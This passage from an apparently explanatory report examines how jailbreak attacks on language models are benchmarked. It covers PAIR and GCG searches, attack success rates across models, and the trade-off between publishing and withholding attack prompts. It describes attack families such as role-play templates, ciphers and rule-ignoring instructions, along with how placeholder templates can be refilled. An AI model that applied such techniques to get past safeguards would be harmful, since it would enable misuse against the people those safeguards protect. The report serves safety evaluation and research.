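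That second result doesn't prove that anyone trained the newer model on the old inputs. The inputs may have been fitted so closely to the old model that they would fail on any other. Suffixes often fail to transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2, where recognition of particular strings is an unlikely cause. Distinguishing the two explanations requires testing unpublished inputs from the original search. If those fail as often as the published ones, recognition is an unlikely explanation.

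*aiXamine* (2026) allows a rough comparison between fixed attacks and a fresh search for new ones. It scores models from 0 to 100 on their resistance to a set of fixed jailbreaks, to cipher attacks, and to PAIR, which serves as the fresh search.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Ciphers | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 3 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
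| Claude 3.5 | 99.1 | 71.6 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 look equally safe against the fixed jailbreaks and ciphers, but their PAIR scores differ by 37 points. All three families with two models in the table improved on PAIR as well as on the older attacks, so their progress can't come only from recognising old prompts. The Claude and GPT families improved much more broadly than Grok. Gemini 3's high scores on the first two tests would have been badly misleading on their own.

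Part of the gap between the columns comes from PAIR being a stronger attack than the fixed jailbreaks, so the gap doesn't directly measure recognition. PAIR gets several attempts at each request, and it did much better than the fixed jailbreaks on GPT-4o and Grok 3. A cleaner experiment would send PAIR's old prompts to each model and then run PAIR again.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried something between replaying old attacks and searching for new ones. They expected companies to have patched widely shared prompts, so they rebuilt 67 mostly public techniques in new wording and combined them. In July 2026, they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four models. A combination counted as a success if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The costs of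 finding one success by random search also appear in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Successes among 1,000 random combinations | Successes among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Blocking a list of known strings would not have stopped these new combinations, so GPT-5.6 Sol's defences must cover more than exact copies of old prompts. This makes broader robustness a more plausible explanation for He and Li's results on the same model. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, such as PAIR and GCG. Their threshold was also so high that a combination that worked on 70% of requests in every area would not have counted.

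A newer model can resist attacks better in one area without improving in others. For biological weapons, experts found ten combinations that worked on Grok 4.3 and none that worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, about as many combinations or more worked on the newer model.

After an update, Gemini similarly seems to have become more robust to He and Li's attack in ordinary chat, but not when it replied through a software tool. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate of one version of the attack in chat fell from 80% on Gemini 3 Pro to 20% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the tool, the rate was 70% before the update and 80% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Google released the update before He and Li published the attack, so the drop in chat is unlikely to be because the model recognised published prompts.

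Skilled people may still succeed where old prompts and automated searches fail. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given when GPT-5 was recent, Davies describes two years of tests with most of the leading AI companies. The team jailbroke every leading model it tested, though this took far more work as the safeguards improved.

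## What researchers publish and what they withhold

Anyone checking a jailbreak result needs the attack prompts, the code and the model's responses. An attacker can use the same prompts and code. A developer can also train a model to refuse those exact prompts, which raises its score on the test without making it much harder to attack.

Two benchmarks handle this conflict in opposite ways. JailbreakBench archives its attack prompts for anyone to download. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026 but withheld the prompts, the code and even the names of the attacks.

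### The open archive

JailbreakBench stores the prompts, responses and judge's verdicts for each attack, along with the attack's settings and number of queries. The leaderboard adds the test date and whether the model ran locally or on a hosted service. A second team can replay the prompts, score the old responses with a new judge, or check whether two attacks had the same query budget, without rebuilding the attacks.

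Chao and colleagues give three reasons for this openness. The code for most jailbreaks is already public, so attackers can make their own prompts. Search engines already provide most of the information in the models' answers. Developers can also use the archived prompts to train more resistant models.

The argument about search engines applies only to the archive's 100 requests. Someone could put a different request, whose answer is hard to find, into an archived template. Training on the archive helps safety, but replaying the archived attacks on a model trained this way is no longer a fair test.

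Within two months, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using the archive's prompts, judge or requests. Chao and colleagues also mention that websites where people shared jailbreaks had gone offline, so informal collections are a poor substitute for it.

### The case for secrecy

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* argues that published prompts make misuse easier, especially against open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally. Developers could also train against public prompts or tune their models to score well with a public judge. Publication is irreversible, so MLCommons considered the worst realistic harm from each release instead of the typical harm.

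Some evidence suggests that defences do better on public prompts than on private ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public sets, including JailbreakBench, and on 145 new private prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the private prompts. Training on public tests could explain this gap, but the private prompts were also harder, because they hid the harm in their context while the public ones were openly harmful. A fair comparison would split one set of prompts at random and publish only half.

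Secrecy makes a result harder to trust. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an organisation that runs a private test and sells related services might favour its clients. They recommend keeping the questions and scoring thresholds private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works this way.

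MLCommons comes close to that approach. It publishes its harm categories, its scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but withholds the judge's component models and instructions. It reserves the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. In the only review it has reported so far, one of its own member organisations reviewed the attack code. This is weaker evidence than a review by outsiders.

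MLCommons also withholds each model's results within each harm category, because it can't yet give a margin of error that includes the judge's mistakes. It expects to publish the results for child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts said they would help organisations that respond to it. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all models.

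Private prompts can leak during testing. Truong and colleagues point out that testing a hosted model means sending every prompt to a company that may log it. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, partly to control who keeps the data, but it still ran them through a hosting company, Together AI.

### Releasing some of the material

Many papers publish only part of what another team would need to reproduce their attacks. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) releases its search code and judges but withholds the templates that worked, so other teams can run a new search but can't rerun the original attacks. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) publishes its templates with placeholders instead of harmful requests, and puts sample responses in a password-protected file. The placeholders offer little protection, since anyone can fill them with requests from AdvBench.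 *ADVERSA* (2026) withholds its successful prompts, but researchers can ask the author for them, so access depends on the author replying.

Withholding code protects less than it used to. Fang and colleagues, whose AI agents rebuilt eight attacks without any official code, acknowledge that their system could also help attackers. *Paper2Skill* says the same of its own system and recommends deciding what to release, and to whom, according to the risk. Missing code may still weaken an attacker's copy, as it did in the tests of five attacks rebuilt with and without official code, but it weakens an honest replication too.

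*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends matching the level of detail to the audience. The public would get a general description, trusted bodies could receive the jailbreak methods, and developers could receive a full account of their model's weaknesses. It also recommends withholding part of every test set to check for contamination. The withheld part may have to be large, because developers can use whatever is public to generate similar training data.

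There is no agreed standard for jailbreak tests yet. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST issued a request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, an international network of government evaluators issued a guide to automated testing (NAAIMES, 2026), but it does not cover attacks on safeguards.

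### How MLCommons ran its test

MLCommons sent about 12,000 public requests to each of 12 models. It kept the requests for which the judge had marked at least two of the 12 responses unsafe, then ranked them by the number of safe responses. Two people chose 24 from the top 75 in each of 11 harm categories, for a total of 264, preferring short, clear requests that would be easy to transform.

The procedure favours requests that most models refuse but a few answer, so an attack can still get more models to answer. However, requests with exactly two unsafe verdicts ranked highest, and a judge that overcounts unsafe responses could have been wrong both times. The 264 requests are also not a random sample of harmful requests, so the rates don't estimate how models respond to harmful requests in general.

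The researchers then applied 12 published single-message jailbreaks, but dropped one from the analysis because of a problem with the judge. Each model received the requests with and without the jailbreaks, under the same settings.

The eight models were the most downloaded that met the entry rules, with at most one per company in each size class. Three were small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five were large (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). Naming them is a step towards openness, since MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* had withheld the names of the models it tested.

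### The resilience gap

The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of safe responses when the researchers add an attack:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of responses that the judge labels safe. It fell from 88.92% with plain requests to 81.35% with attacks, a drop of 7.57 percentage points. Each response counts once in both conditions, so the attacks don't benefit from extra attempts.

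| Harm category | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The rates under attack are similar in every category, so most of the variation in the gap comes from the plain requests. MLCommons explains that an attack has more refusals to overcome where models nearly always refuse. But the plain rates come from small samples. They are consistent with 192 responses per category, one per request from each model, so the 1.56% for violent crimes would be three responses. The fall for sexual content could easily be chance, since the plain rate alone has a margin of error of about 6 points.

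Attacks based on role-play or templates had the highest unsafe rate, at 35.7%, followed by those that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Attacks that encode the request, tell the model to ignore its rules or make small changes to the text had rates of 12.0% to 14.9%, only slightly above the rate for plain requests.

The gap also differed sharply between models. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the other five must have averaged about −0.5 points, so the overall increase came entirely from the small models. Gemma 4 31B is in the larger class, although the smaller class includes models with up to 31 billion parameters. It may have slightly more than 31 billion. Moving it to the smaller class would lower the small models' average, because its gap was negative.

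### Models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to attacked requests than to plain ones. MLCommons offers several possible explanations and can't yet choose between them:

- The model didn't understand the disguised request, so it gave a harmless answer.
- The model answered in a disguised form, such as a code, and the judge failed to recognise the harm.
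- The model recognised the jailbreak and refused because of its form, whatever the request inside it.

Putting harmless questions in the same disguises would help here too, because a model that reacts to the disguise itself would refuse them. People would still have to decode some of the responses to find harm that the judge had missed. MLCommons says it may test separately for refusals triggered by the form of a jailbreak.

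A model with a negative gap may still be easy to jailbreak. A few months earlier, FAR.AI had found that a jailbreak from social media worked on every request it sent to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two results are compatible because MLCommons averaged over 11 attacks.

### A judge that overcounts

The judge's mistakes make all these rates uncertain. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly marked 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. MLCommons had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms.

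The judge's 37.9% false positive rate can't apply to the whole benchmark. A judge with these error rates would label at least 37.9% of responses unsafe even if none were, yet the measured rates are 11% and 19%. The responses used to check the judge were probably harder to classify than most. They came from only 15 requests. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, and one person labelled the other 819. Researchers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

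MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model, which removes any error common to all of them. But attacked responses are harder to judge than plain ones, and this alone could create a gap between their measured unsafe rates. Suppose 7% of responses are really unsafe in both conditions and the judge catches 83.6% of them. If it also wrongly flags 5.6% of safe plain responses and 13.8% of safe attacked ones, the measured rates will be 11.1% and 18.7%, almost exactly the published figures. This is an extreme case, but ruling it out would require the judge's separate error rates for plain and attacked responses from these eight models.

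### Rates that MLCommons could not reproduce

MLCommons reports that it sometimes couldn't reproduce an attack's published success rate, and gives several possible reasons. In some papers an attack succeeds if the model doesn't refuse, while in others the answer must fulfil the harmful request. Teams that agree on a definition may still use different judges. Some of the attacks are several years old, and the models in the original papers may have been easier to attack. An attack fitted to one model may also work poorly on others.

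These explanations are plausible, but MLCommons doesn't report how many attacks fell short, which ones or by how much. Readers therefore can't check the explanations or tell whether a mistake in the new code contributed.

The failures in MLCommons's tests are also a different kind of evidence from Jailbreak Foundry's closer results, which came from matched settings. MLCommons ran every attack on the same three models, with its own requests and judge, so an attack could have a low success rate because it didn't generalise, even if it would reproduce in its original setting. These trials used about 15 requests, so a success rate near 50% on a single model has a margin of error of about 25 points.

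### Choices that affect the result

MLCommons also used those trials to choose which version of each attack went into the benchmark, keeping the configurations with the highest success rates. This is reasonable for a stress test, because an attacker would also tune an attack, and the final test used different requests, so a lucky score in the trials didn't carry over. But the benchmark's success rates are probably higher than they would be for the same attacks at their default settings.

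When an attack produced a broken or incomplete prompt, MLCommons replaced that prompt with one from another attack in the same category. A real attacker would sometimes get broken prompts too, so the replacements may make the attacks look more reliable than they are.

Qwen 2.5 7B had an unfair disadvantage. One attack had used the same model to write its prompts, which the benchmark's own rules prohibited, and MLCommons noticed only after the test. It calculates how much this could matter. Let R be the model's unsafe rate over 11 equally weighted attacks. If the affected attack succeeded every time, removing it would lower the rate by

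$$R-\frac{11R-1}{10}=\frac{1-R}{10}$$

For example, if R were 40%, the fall would be 6 points. The fall would be smaller if that attack had a lower success rate, so this is the largest change that removing the attack could make. MLCommons says the change would not affect the model's grade.

However, Qwen was also one of the three models used to choose the configurations. That choice affected all 11 attacks, but the calculation covers only one. The resulting bias also matters for the overall result, because the whole increase comes from the three small models, including Qwen.

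MLCommons selected ten models for the panel, but two soon became unavailable on the hosting service Together AI. MLCommons had aimed for five models in each size class, so the missing two were probably both small. If they had shown the same 21-point gap as the other small models, the headline gap would have been about 10 points instead of 7.6.

### A record for one re-run

Incomplete records are a problem well beyond this benchmark. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine common faults in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these faults. One of the faults, failing to identify the exact model, appeared in more than a fifth of the papers.

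Suppose a team wants to know why two papers reported success rates of 84% and 23% for a shared GCG suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The team runs five new searches and tests each resulting suffix on 100 requests that the search didn't use. The table gives a made-up record of this re-run.

| Item | Entry | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Llama-2-7B-Chat, identifier of the exact weights, 16-bit precision, run locally on 3–7 November 2026 | A different or compressed version of the model |
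| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.8, limit of 1,024 tokens, empty system prompt, exact chat format | Answers cut short, or an added instruction that changes refusals |
| Attempts | Ten responses per request, numbered in order | A best-of-10 rate compared with a one-shot rate |
| Seeds | Five search seeds, with every result reported | One lucky search presented as typical |
| Judge and its error rates | Model version and instructions; accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures on hand-labelled responses from this test | Overcounting or undercounting |
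| Saved responses | All 4,920 that the model returned, each with its prompt and verdict | Empty or irrelevant answers counted as successes |
| Failures | Eight requests in the fifth search got no response because of a memory error; the team counted them as unsuccessful | A rate raised by leaving out failed cases |

The precision of a model's weights belongs in the first row because Evertz and colleagues found that compressing the weights changes how well the model resists jailbreaks. For a hosted model, they recommend recording the exact version or the date of access.

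Counting only the first response to each request gives the five searches success rates of 20%, 25%, 38%, 47% and 80%, with a mean of 42%. Readers can see from these rates that the search seed matters a great deal, and that two teams running one search each could honestly report rates as far apart as the published ones. If the team had reported only its best search, the rate would have been 80%. Leaving out the eight failed requests would have raised that to 80 out of 92, or 87%, which looks like a successful reproduction of the 84%.

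The judge's error rates allow a rough correction to the mean:

$$\frac{0.42-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.40$$

The judge's mistakes therefore make little difference here. Anyone who doubts the hand labels can relabel the saved responses. Readers can also use the responses to calculate a best-of-10 rate and compare it with a paper that counted ten attempts.

The team could publish every entry in the table but give the suffixes and the saved responses only to approved reviewers. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so that reviewers could confirm they had the originals. But if the search code is public too, someone else may be able to find the same suffixes using the seeds and the exact model version. To keep the suffixes private, the team would have to withhold the seeds as well, and even then a fresh search might find others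 that work.
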